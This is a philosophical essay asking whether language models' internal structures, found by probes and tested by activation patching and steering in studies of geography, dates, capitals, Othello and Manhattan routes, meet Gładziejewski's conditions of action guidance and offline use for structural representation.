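# Action guidance and offline use: do language models' internal structures meet two conditions on structural representation?

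## Maps, inner models and text predictors

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Researchers have found patterns in the numbers inside such networks that mirror what texts are about, such as the latitudes and longitudes of cities, the squares of an Othello board, and the street plan of Manhattan. Philosophers call a structure a structural representation if it stands for something else, its target, because the relations among its parts mirror the relations among the target's parts. A road map is a familiar example. People steer by road maps, and they can also study them at home, far from the streets shown. The question is whether a language model uses its inner structures in similar ways or only contains them.

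### The map as prototype

Paweł Gładziejewski's *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2015) starts from a complaint by another philosopher, William Ramsey, that cognitive scientists will call almost anything a representation if it sits between a stimulus and a response. One of Ramsey's examples is the frog's "bug detector", a group of cells that respond to a passing fly and set off the tongue. Ramsey sees no reason to add that these cells represent the fly. He argues that anyone who calls an inner structure a representation must explain what job it does that makes it one, and he calls this the job description challenge.

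Gładziejewski meets it by picking something that everybody already accepts as a representation, writing down what it does for its users, and checking whether the inner structure does the same. He picks the map. Its use has four properties:

1. Structural similarity: the layout of the map mirrors the layout of the terrain.
2. Action guidance: people decide what to do by the map, whether they are walking or only judging a distance in their heads, and they do better the more closely it matches the terrain.
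3. Detachability: the map can do this offline, when the terrain is out of sight, be it around the next corner or on another continent.
4. Error detection: users can find out that something is wrong with the map or with their use of it.

People using a city map cannot compare it with the city from above, so they learn of errors when they follow the map and fail, for example by reaching a wall where it shows a street. They cannot tell from the failure alone whether the map is out of date or they have misjudged their position on it.

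The inner structures Gładziejewski had in mind are generative models. According to predictive coding theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals using an inner model of what in the world causes them. Someone who sees orange fur with black stripes, for example, may be facing a tiger or a plush toy. The model encodes how common each is, what sights and sounds each tends to cause, and how each behaves over time, and its structure is supposed to mirror the world's in these respects. A person who mistakes a live tiger for a toy may try to hug it and get hurt, so success in action depends on how good the model is. The model makes its predictions before the signals arrive, which gives it at least some detachment from them, and a large gap between predicted and actual signals indicates error. Gładziejewski argues that if brains work as predictive coding theory holds, they contain representations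 in a demanding sense.

All four properties are needed because smaller sets would include things that plainly represent nothing. A key opens a door only if its shape matches the lock, so success depends on a structural similarity, yet nobody thinks that the key represents the lock. Detachability probably does more than error detection to exclude the key, since a person whose key will not turn has detected an error. Detachability and action guidance are not enough by themselves either. Gładziejewski accepts, following Anthony Chemero, that a structure can guide an organism's dealings with its surroundings offline and still not count as a representation in any useful sense.

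Gładziejewski (2015), in the companion paper *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, offers the four properties as jointly sufficient for representation, but does not claim that each is necessary. A mechanism with all four is similar enough to clear cases of representation to count as one. He doubts that "representation" has a strict definition. A language model whose internal structures failed one condition might therefore still have representations of some kind, but this argument would not establish that it does. He grants that the standard is restrictive, and accepts this to keep the word from becoming empty.

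### Structural resemblance

For structural similarity, Gładziejewski borrows a definition from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Take two systems, $S_V = (V, R_V)$ and $S_O = (O, R_O)$. Here $V$ is a set of objects that do the representing, such as dots on paper, and $R_V$ is a set of relations among them; $O$ and $R_O$ are the objects and relations of the target. $S_V$ resembles $S_O$ if, for at least some objects in $V$ and some relations in $R_V$, there is a one-to-one mapping $f$ from $V$ to $O$ and a one-to-one mapping $g$ from $R_V$ to $R_O$ such that

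$$r(v_1,\dots,v_n)\ \Rightarrow\ g(r)\big(f(v_1),\dots,f(v_n)\big).$$

The dots correspond to things, and relations among the dots correspond to relations among the things. Whenever some dots stand in a relation, the things they correspond to stand in the corresponding relation.

Suppose a map shows three buildings, A, B and C, as the dots A′, B′ and C′, with A′ two centimetres from B′ and six from C′. The mapping $f$ pairs each dot with its building, and $g$ pairs the relation "nearer to this than to that" on paper with the same relation on the ground. If the map is accurate, building A is nearer to B than to C, so a walker at A who wants the shorter trip can use the map to choose B. Now suppose the town demolishes B and rebuilds it on the far side of C. The unchanged map no longer matches the buildings, and a walker who relies on it takes the longer trip.

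The paired relations can be of different kinds. On a weather map, the spacing between lines stands for how steeply air pressure changes. In a neural network, closeness between two lists of numbers could stand for closeness between two cities.

Because the definition requires a match between only some objects and some relations, almost any structure resembles many others. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against inferring representation from a correspondence alone. The resemblance could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a resemblance to something else, such as patterns in language that happen to mirror the world. Gładziejewski therefore requires an exploited similarity, meaning that the system's success depends on the degree of similarity, and does so because of how the system works and not by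 luck. In the example of the rebuilt town, changing the match changes the walker's success.

### What a text predictor is

A language model in its basic form is a text predictor. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names often take several tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that the tokenizer of the Pythia model family split 97% of a large set of names into more than one token, with a median of three.

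A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer revises every token's list and can use the lists for earlier tokens to do so. The network uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, $p(t_{k+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$.

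Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model's layers compute, and any inner map the model uses should be detectable in them. Williams describes a layer with $n$ units as a space with $n$ dimensions and the layer's state at a given moment as a point in that space. This description makes it meaningful to say that Paris and Lyon lie close together inside a model.

A forward pass yields only probabilities for the next token. A simple procedure outside the network picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes.

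Training sets the weights, the constants that govern what each layer computes. In pre-training, developers run the network over enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights at each step to lower $-\log p$ for the token that came next. Later training uses other signals. Human raters judge whole answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Alternatively, a program checks whether a calculation is right or code passes its tests, and the result serves as a reward. A similarity counts as exploited only relative to some success, and success means something different at each stage of training.

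Many of these systems are, in Williams's phrase, text-bound. Apart from the raters' signals, their inputs, outputs and training data consist only of text. Action guidance and offline use seem hard to apply to such a system. Its only outputs are predictions about text, which are an unusual kind of action, if they are actions at all. It also never runs without text as input, so it is hard to say when it would be offline.

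### Reading activations and changing them

To look for a map in a model's activations, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model that learns to predict one piece of information from them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed 39,585 place names to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted the matrix $W$ in $\hat{Y} = AW$, where each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name and $\hat{Y}$ holds the predicted latitudes and longitudes. On names left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.911. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that predicted the average coordinates for every place would score about 0.

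Gurnee and Tegmark say that such a score does not show that the model uses the coordinates. The activations could contain the information without any later layer using it. The geographic information could also come from the probe's training. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn coordinates for each country's centre and assign them to every place in that country. It would then score fairly well even if the model had no map. To test for this, they withheld whole countries when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were withheld, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself contains some spatial information.

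Barenholtz tested a simpler explanation on the same dataset. Static word vectors assign each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from which other words it tends to appear with, and no network processes the name. Probes on these vectors still reached an $R^2$ between 0.50 and 0.59. Probes on Llama-2 do considerably better, but by Barenholtz's analysis, most of that advantage comes from putting places in the right country and little from ordering them correctly within it. One would expect a high probe score from an inner map, but also roughly the same score from a very rich set of associations between "Lyon" and other French words.

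Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model. One method, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while swapping in the stored activations at one layer. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the swapped activations caused the change. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) repeats the swap at every layer to find where it has the largest effect.

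*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching provides "rigorous causal proof", which is too strong. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a more careful reading from the interpretability researchers Heimersheim and Nanda. On their reading, patching gives evidence that certain activations contribute to an output in a particular set-up, but it does not fully explain how the model computes that output.

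In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to a model's activations, rather than copying activations from another run, and observes how the output changes. The vector is commonly the difference between the model's average activations under two contrasting conditions. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports a related edit to a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The researchers altered the network's activations until a probe's output for one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

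In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give probably the clearest comparison of reading a model's internal structure and changing it. Their network was trained only on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. A probe recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988, but they say they have not shown that the model uses this layout.

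They have more evidence about the model's code for its current position. They chose pairs of intersections, X and T, each one move away from the same destination but by different moves. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the vector for X from the activations and added the vector for T. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then picked the move that reaches the destination from T. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of scenes with vectors for random intersections. So the model's next move depends on its position code. This doesn't show whether the model's success also depends on how closely the relations among those codes match the street grid, which exploited similarity requires.

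The same experiments show that there can be a large gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. A linear probe identified the current intersection with about 98% accuracy, but when Beckmann and colleagues steered the model with the probe's own directions, the edit worked in at most 59% of scenes.

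## What it is for a structure to guide action

A system is guided by a structure when it meets three requirements. Its processing must be sensitive to the structure, so that a different structure would make it do something different. Its success must depend on how closely the structure matches the target. And what the structure guides must be action. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

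### A car with a groove for a map

Gładziejewski illustrates action guidance with the example of a toy car, which he takes from Ramsey, who took it from Robert Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls, though nothing in the car detects them. The car contains a groove with the same S shape as the track, and a rudder slides along the groove as the car moves forward. The rudder turns the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels, so the car turns left and right where the groove does.

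Gładziejewski calls the steering wheel the consumer of the groove. A consumer is a part that can succeed at its job only if what it does suits outside conditions. It has direct causal contact with an inner structure but not with those conditions, and it does its job properly only if the structure resembles them. He borrows the term from Ruth Millikan, for whom a part has its job because of its evolutionary history. For Gładziejewski, a part's job is whatever it contributes to the mechanism it belongs to, so a machine can contain a consumer too.

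If someone disconnects the rudder and steers the car by clockwork, the groove still matches the track, but the car no longer meets the sensitivity requirement. Similarly, a network may not use the information that a probe finds in it.

Now suppose the rudder only operates a switch that cuts the engine at the end of the groove, and a rail keeps the car on the track. The car's behavior still depends on the groove, but only on its length, so a zigzag of the same length would work equally well. The car is sensitive to the groove but doesn't exploit the groove's resemblance to the track.

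The original car does exploit the resemblance between its groove and the track. It crashes if someone bends the groove out of shape or puts the car on a different track. Because changing either the groove or the track can change whether the car succeeds, Gładziejewski calls the resemblance causally relevant. He adds that any explanation of how the car gets through would be badly incomplete without the resemblance.

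The match does not have to be perfect, because a closer match helps only in the respects that matter for the task. Gładziejewski points out that an architect planning a housing estate needs a far more detailed map than a tourist does, and that the extra detail would only confuse the tourist.

### Six junctions on a ring road

The second demand concerns degrees of match, so an example with countable successes is useful. A ring road has six junctions, labelled A to F clockwise. To get from one to another, a driver finds both on a map, counts how many junctions clockwise the second is from the first, and drives that many clockwise. Each of the six starting points has five possible destinations, so there are 30 possible trips, all of which succeed if the map is accurate.

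Suppose a misprint swaps B and C, so that the map reads A, C, B, D, E, F. A driver going from A to B counts two junctions, drives two, and ends up at C. Only 12 of the 30 trips still succeed. If the misprint also swaps D and E, only six do.

To see why, number the places on the ring from 0 to 5, clockwise from A. Let $p(X)$ be the true place of junction $X$ and $m(X)$ its place on the map. The driver drives $m(Y)-m(X)$ junctions, while the trip requires $p(Y)-p(X)$, both counted round the ring. The two numbers agree exactly when

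$$m(X)-p(X)\ \equiv\ m(Y)-p(Y) \pmod 6.$$

A trip succeeds if the map misplaces both ends by the same amount in the same direction, because the two errors cancel. After the first swap, B is one place too far clockwise, C is one place too far counterclockwise, and the other four junctions are in the right place, so the 4 × 3 = 12 trips among those four succeed. After the second swap, D has the same error as B, and E has the same error as C. The driver can still travel between A and F, between B and D, and between C and E, in either direction.

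Two more maps show which resemblance the driver exploits. If the printer shifts every label one place clockwise, every junction is in the wrong place, but all 30 trips still succeed because the driver relies only on relations between junctions. If the printer instead reverses the order, so that the map reads A, F, E, D, C, B, only the six trips between opposite junctions succeed. The reversed map perfectly preserves which junctions are next to each other, but the driver relies on how far clockwise one junction is from another. So one can't say how good the match is without saying what the system does with the structure.

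A driver could also use a list of 30 separate instructions, such as "from A to B, drive one", instead of a map. A correct list also gets the driver through all 30 trips, so telling the two apart requires looking at errors. One wrong entry in the list spoils one trip, whereas swapping two labels on the map spoils 18, and anyone who knows how the driver uses the map can predict which 18. To show that a neural network exploits a similarity, an experimenter would want to find failures that spread in this way.

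### Three things called action

Gładziejewski uses "action" for three things. The first is ordinary travel, in which people act on their desires and intentions and use a map to decide where to turn.

The second is cognitive action, such as judging a distance or comparing routes without leaving home. Gładziejewski also counts making decisions, sorting things into categories and working out what other people think. In the ring road example, suppose someone at home uses the misprinted map to say how many junctions clockwise B is from A. They answer two, which is wrong. Over all 30 such questions, they would score 30, 12 and 6 with the three maps, as the driver did. They exploit the same similarity as the driver, but they succeed by judging correctly instead of by arriving.

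The third sense is active inference, which in predictive coding theory means acting so that incoming signals come to match predictions. A person who sees a tiger might predict that they will not be near it, then make the prediction true by running away. Gładziejewski introduces this sense because the ordinary one presupposes desires and intentions. A theory that used desires and intentions to explain how the brain represents anything would in effect put a small person inside the head, whose mind would also need explaining. Active inference requires only activity that the system controls and that serves to reduce prediction error.

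Gładziejewski does not count every successful predictor as an agent, because he holds that organisms do not minimise prediction error "just for the sake of it". He relies on a version of the theory due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which reducing error helps an organism avoid states with high surprisal. The surprisal of an event is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the event's probability for that kind of organism. Long starvation and severe injury have high surprisal for a human being. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, gives Friston's example of a fish, which one can expect to find in water. Roughly, an organism that keeps surprisal low stays in the states in which its kind can live.

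Success in active inference therefore depends on the inner model. A model that matches the causes in the world produces more accurate hypotheses about what is there. Acting on accurate hypotheses leaves less prediction error, and an organism with less prediction error is less likely to end up in a state that threatens it. This holds only on average. Gładziejewski, following Jakob Hohwy, notes that someone who mistakes a tiger for a plush toy may occasionally get away with it, but over many encounters the mistake will produce more error than recognizing the tiger would.

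Because active inference is tied to survival, it does not cover everything that predicts well. It excludes a text predictor, for example, even though pre-training lowers the same quantity, $-\log p$, for the next token.

It is less clear that Gładziejewski needs this tie for action guidance in general. In the companion paper he again says that a mechanism succeeds by helping to keep an organism alive, or more exactly, far from thermodynamic equilibrium. But the toy car in the same paper is not alive, and it succeeds by getting through the bends. People who judge a distance correctly from a map have also succeeded, whether or not it helps them survive. The most natural reading is probably that survival sets the standard of success for organisms, while other systems can have other standards. That leaves open what could set the standard for a system that isn't alive.

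### Guidance without correspondence

Some philosophers have tried to build a theory of representation on action guidance alone. In *Content and action*, Rosenberg and Anderson (2004) proposed the guidance theory, on which a state represents something because of how it guides action. Gładziejewski's *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* discusses their later definition, on which an inner item represents an entity for a subject just in case the subject standardly uses items of that type to guide its actions, bodily or cognitive, with respect to that entity. For example, to act "with respect to" a fly, a subject must have a reason for the act, behave as if the inner item carried information about the fly, and monitor the fly for the change the subject expects to bring about.

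Anderson and Rosenberg's definition does not require resemblance. They allow that some representations guide action by sharing a structure with their targets, but they treat this as one way among others. They think rival theories give too much weight to how the world affects an organism and too little to what the organism does with the result. On their theory, a representation is in error if its guidance is at least part of the reason an action fails.

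Gładziejewski objects that the theory counts too many things as representations, and he uses Anderson and Rosenberg's own example, the frog that snaps at flies. They hold that cells in the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, represent flies because the cells guide the snapping. Gładziejewski thinks these cells, like Ramsey's bug detector, are only a link in a causal chain from fly to tongue.

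Anderson and Rosenberg reply that the frog is more than a causal chain, because the link between stimulus and response is not fixed. Bits of paper can set off the same cells as flies. If a surgeon removes the tectum on one side, the nerve from the eye eventually grows into the other side, and the frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. They contrast the frog with a slime mould, in which light controls movement directly. Gładziejewski answers that the paper and the flies share the properties that trigger the cells, such as being small, dark and moving, and that the surgery has merely rerouted a causal chain. An electrician could do the same with a light switch, which nobody thinks represents anything.

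He presses a similar objection against Mark Bickhard, who holds that an inner state which prepares an organism for a possible action represents the conditions under which that action would succeed. His counterexample is a simulated creature that Randall Beer evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. As a shape falls, rival patterns of activity in the creature's network compete until one produces a catch or an escape. These patterns seem to meet Bickhard's criterion, yet Beer found no model of the surroundings in the network and no states that reliably correlated with circles or diamonds. If this is right, a system can choose well between actions without anything like a map.

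Gładziejewski's positive proposal starts from three people finding their way through an unfamiliar city. One follows a local who knows the way, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. All three have a guide, but only the map user relies on a correspondence between the guide and the city. Gładziejewski concludes that a theory of representation needs both guidance and correspondence, and that the guidance must succeed because the correspondence holds. The correspondence also has to be structural. If an inner state only had to occur reliably when its target is present, the frog's fly detector would count as a representation after all.

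Gładziejewski does not deny that representations are for guiding action, but it does not follow that anything that guides action is a representation, just as cars are for covering long distances but not everything that does so is a car. Anderson and Chemero have granted this, and Gładziejewski replies that they must then explain what else a representation requires. In *Guidance, Selection, and Representation* (2009), Roberts argues that the guidance theory cannot explain an important kind of perceptual misrepresentation, and would base representation on selecting actions instead of guiding them. Anderson and Chemero respond in *Affordances and intentionality* that his criticisms fail.

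The two-factor view raises the standard of evidence for anyone studying a neural network. An edit that changes the output, like the one to the Manhattan network's position code, is evidence of guidance but not yet of correspondence.

### The key and the lock

Put briefly, a structural representation explains a system's success under three conditions:

1. The system has a task, such as a rat's task of finding its way to a place.
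2. The outcome depends on a part of the system that structurally resembles something relevant to the task, such as a map-like pattern in the rat's brain.
3. The system's success depends on how close the resemblance is.

When all three hold, calling the inner map accurate or inaccurate helps to explain why the rat arrives or gets lost.

Keys also seem to meet these conditions, though they do not represent locks. Gładziejewski takes this example from François Tonneau. *Predictive coding and representationalism* uses it to show that exploited similarity is not enough by itself for representation. In the companion paper, it is meant to show that similarity and action guidance might not be enough even together, which is one reason he adds the other two conditions.

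The first use seems better, because it is doubtful that a key guides anything. A driver with a different map drives past a different number of junctions, but a person with a different key makes the same turn of the wrist and only the result differs. The key's shape affects whether the person succeeds, not what they do, so the key fails the demand for sensitivity. People find out that a key fits poorly from the lock itself, with the key already in it, so the fact that they try another when one sticks does not seem to show that the key's shape guides them.

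Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, explains that a matching structure represents its target only if something uses it as a surrogate for that target. Matching alone is not enough because it runs in both directions. If a picture matches a rabbit, the rabbit also matches the picture, but only the picture represents anything. Tonneau repeats Ramsey's example of driftwood that happens to lie in a pattern showing the way to a lake. The driftwood represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. A key can also become a surrogate if a locksmith studies it to work out the inside of a lock across town, and it then no longer sounds odd to say that the key represents the lock.

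Tonneau doubts that anything inside a head could have this role, because there is nobody in there to use it. Gładziejewski's notion of a consumer is an answer to that doubt, since a consumer doesn't have to understand anything. The steering wheel is a consumer, and it uses the groove in place of the track.

Simple detectors are a harder case than keys. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, argues that they all meet the action-guidance condition, and that some meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. A thermostat shows why this is plausible. Its metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of temperatures, and the heating comes on at the right time only if the two orders agree. Taken literally, the definitions imply that the strip guides what the thermostat does through an exploited similarity.

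Defenders of structural representation could accept that the strip represents temperature in a very thin sense. It seems more promising for them to say that detectors and maps differ in degree. The strip mirrors a single ordering, and the thermostat uses it only to switch the heating on or off. The ring-road map mirrors the distance between every pair of six junctions, and the driver can use it for 30 different trips.

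## Whether language models use the structures found in them

Because nobody put a map of the world into a language model, finding one there with a probe wouldn't show that the model uses it. A thermostat clearly uses its metal strip, since its maker put the strip there to control the heating. For the language model, researchers need further experiments to show that it uses the map and that its success depends on the map's accuracy. They can test both without settling whether producing text is a kind of action.

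Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, uses the terms causal sensitivity and success relevance to separate the two questions. Shea's example of a structure without causal sensitivity is the color of neurons. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and the order of their hues might happen to match the order of some things in the person's surroundings. No process in the brain responds to hue, so the match has no effect. Williams's example of a structure without success relevance is a frog's brain in which distances between patterns of activity match, by chance, distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The brain may well respond to the distances between its own activity patterns, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies.

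Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relations that make up a structure. If an experimenter edits one activation and the output changes, this shows that the model is sensitive to that activation, but not that it is sensitive to how the activation relates to others. Williams makes this point about experiments by Meng and colleagues, who traced the effects of editing particular activations when a model recalls a fact.

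### Dates, places and capitals

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes for time as well as place. For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.835 on the death years of historical figures and 0.885 on the release dates of songs, films and books. When the researchers withheld whole blocks of data, predictions of dates worsened less than predictions of places. Withholding a century raised the error on historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. This makes it less likely that the probe merely assembled a timeline from separate labels for each century.

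To find out whether the model uses any of this, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. The activations of one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model correlate at 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts that name a famous song, film or book and its creator and end with "was written in 19", then fixed that neuron's activation at a range of values. The model's predicted decade changed in every case. They also set single neurons to zero and searched Wikipedia articles for the words whose prediction worsened most. Setting one "space neuron" to zero cut the probability of "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", a phrase about Mount Etna, to about a seventh.

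So these neurons affect the model's output at least some of the time. But the first test used three works, and the published results of the second cover only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron. Neither tests relations very directly. For example, a neuron that made later digits more likely after "19" would pass the first test even if the model had no timeline on which one song comes before another. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a more flexible probe to the same kind of data, fitting a curve to the activations for release dates and a surface to those for places in the United States. With a better description of the structure's shape, an experimenter could test relations more directly by moving a song's activation along the curve and checking whether the model's answers about which songs are earlier or later change to match.

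Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, come closer to testing a relation. They gave GPT2-Medium, a small language model, a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. After each layer, they converted the activations into a next-token prediction, as if the network ended there. At layer 18 the leading word was "Poland", and at the end of layer 19 it was "Warsaw". The switch came from one component of the layer, which adds a vector to the activations it receives:

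$$x_{\text{Warsaw}} \approx x_{\text{Poland}} + o_{\text{city}}.$$

They saved the vector $o_{\text{city}}$ and inserted it into the model's last layers while the model processed a repeating string of nonsense, "table mug free China". The string has nothing to do with capitals, yet "Beijing" became the model's top-ranked word.

Across all the countries, the insertion moved the right capital from about tenth place to about third on average. It put the capital first in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37%, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to weak associations between some countries and their capitals, for example because training texts rarely mention the country. Occasionally a wrong city came up, such as Vienna for Armenia.

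Williams takes this as a hint of causal sensitivity. If the model gets from Poland to Warsaw by the same step that leads from France to Paris, then the length and direction of that step affect the output, whereas a neuron's color never does. He calls this a somewhat speculative extension of the findings and says more experiments are needed to show whether models work out such steps by comparing one pair of points with another.

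The 37% is less damaging than it looks, because a vector that fails when inserted into nonsense text may still work in an ordinary question. However, Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital. When the prompt already contained the answer, removing many of the components that add such vectors reduced the model's accuracy relatively little.

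### One wrong square in Othello

The board game Othello provides better evidence, because a single fact about the board affects many moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a player can move to a square therefore depends on discs that may be several squares away.

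*Emergent World Representations* describes a network trained on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because the researchers trained another network on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time when tested on games that began with that move. A two-layer probe misread 1.7% of squares in the first network, compared with about 26% in a network with random weights.

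The researchers tried their one-square edits on 1,000 positions. Using the changed board to judge legality, they counted an error for each illegal move among the network's top moves and each legal move it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On a second set of 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the right moves for those boards from similar games, because there are none.

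These figures are also evidence about success. After an edit, the network's moves suit the altered board rather than the actual game. The legal moves on the two boards differ by about 2.7 on average, so one wrong square causes roughly that many errors about the actual game. Anyone who knows the rules can work out in advance which moves will be wrong. The errors spread like those of a driver whose ring-road map has two labels swapped, and they are hard to explain if the network has only a list of separate associations. But the experiment changed one square at a time, so it does not show how quickly success declines as more squares are wrong.

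*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler code in the same network. Linear probes had distinguished black discs from white with only about 75% accuracy, but they reached 99.6% when classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations was enough to change a square, and it cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

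They also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Late in a game most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that needs only a few facts about each square. Edits to the board still worked late in games, with 0.112 errors on average. The network therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, so evidence that it uses the board does not show that all of its successes depend on the board.

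Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, far above the less than 0.2% expected if errors on the two moves were independent and equally likely. Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear mappings between the activations of different models and found them highly similar, which they count as stronger evidence for an internal board representation than probes give. The similarity is good evidence that different models develop similar structures, but it doesn't show that the models use them.

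Othello is an unusually favorable case for testing whether models represent the world, because a list of moves is tied more closely to the board than most writing is to its subject. The moves completely determine the board, and in random games each legal move is equally likely, so a network that predicts the text well has to predict which moves are legal.

### Maps of the world and maps of words

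The way people use words reflects some of the structure of the world they write about. For example, they mention Lyon alongside Paris more often than alongside Osaka. A model could contain a structure that matches these patterns of word use, rely on it to predict text, and succeed entirely because of that match. A probe would still find a map of France, because the patterns resemble France's geography.

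Williams illustrates this rival explanation with color words. Abdou and colleagues gave language models words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" and found that the similarities between the resulting activations mirrored, to a modest degree, the similarities between the colors. But people also use the words for similar colors in similar sentences. The models may exploit the match between their activations and how the words are used, and the match with the colors may be a side effect. Williams's explanation only requires a model to capture how certain groups of words pattern together, not to memorize its training texts.

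Some earlier work supports the rival explanation. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) presents static word vectors in which Paris − France + Italy comes out close to Rome. The way GPT2-Medium gets from Poland to Warsaw looks similar, so it could well reflect how people write about countries and capitals. Barenholtz's probes on static word vectors suggest the same about places, since they recovered a good part of the world's geography without any language model.

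*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as evidence that the models' representations "go beyond mere statistical associations", but Barenholtz's results undercut that inference.

The two explanations may be compatible, depending on what counts as success for a language model. A traveler who finds the way with a photograph of a map depends on the photograph matching the streets, not just the map. If word use is a kind of map of the world, a model that copies it might depend on the world in the same way. But the streets matter to the traveler's success because the traveler has to get somewhere in them. They would not matter to a copyist who only had to reproduce the map, mistakes included. Likewise, the world would not matter to a model's success if the model only had to reproduce word use.

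### When the capital moves

Williams illustrates this with an imaginary case. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, most people don't hear about it and keep writing that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it keeps answering "Warsaw" too.

If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but people kept writing that it was Warsaw, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but predict the next word as well as ever. Its match with the world would have got worse while its match with word use stayed the same, but this wouldn't by itself show which match its success depends on. We can't tell whether its success has declined without first saying which of these is its task, and the same network with the same activations fits both descriptions.

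Williams answers that training history determines the task. He takes the idea from Shea, who applies it mainly to living things. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying objects. The habit persisted because most of those objects were flies, which are food. So a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed, even though the speck was small and dark. Shea recognizes three processes that can make a habit persist: natural selection, a contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Training a language model is a case of learning from feedback.

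A base model has only gone through pre-training, which never penalizes a likely continuation for being false. Its task is therefore to predict text, and its output "Warsaw" in the Polish case is a success.

Many models are then trained on human ratings, often through a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Raters may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and those who follow these instructions mark down false answers because they are false. Williams concludes that a model trained in this way can acquire the task of giving true answers. A model with that task fails at it if it answers "Warsaw" after the capital has moved, whether or not anyone has noticed.

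This overstates the contrast. In Williams's story most people have not heard about Kraków, so a rater asked that week would probably prefer "Warsaw". Ratings penalize what raters believe to be false. Williams could say that raters used to reward "Warsaw" because they believed it was the capital, and that they believed it because it was. But people wrote "Warsaw" in the pre-training text for the same reason, so both training signals depend on the truth indirectly, through what people believe.

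Training on human ratings still differs from pre-training. A base model has to predict novels, jokes and mistakes as faithfully as anything else, and pre-training never penalizes a prediction because the predicted text is false. Raters can reject an answer for being false, which seems enough to give a rated model some tasks that concern the world, at least when raters know the answer or look it up. When raters share a mistaken belief, it is doubtful that their ratings set a standard of truth rather than one of agreement with raters. Training in which a program runs the model's code or checks its arithmetic avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the answer.

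Training history could also change what a structure counts as a map of without changing the structure itself. Developers start the second stage of training from the base model, so a structure that at first counted only as a map of word use could come to count as a map of countries. This may seem odd, but Williams accepts that success depends on facts outside the model, and there are familiar precedents. For example, a piece of driftwood can become a map when somebody starts to steer by it.

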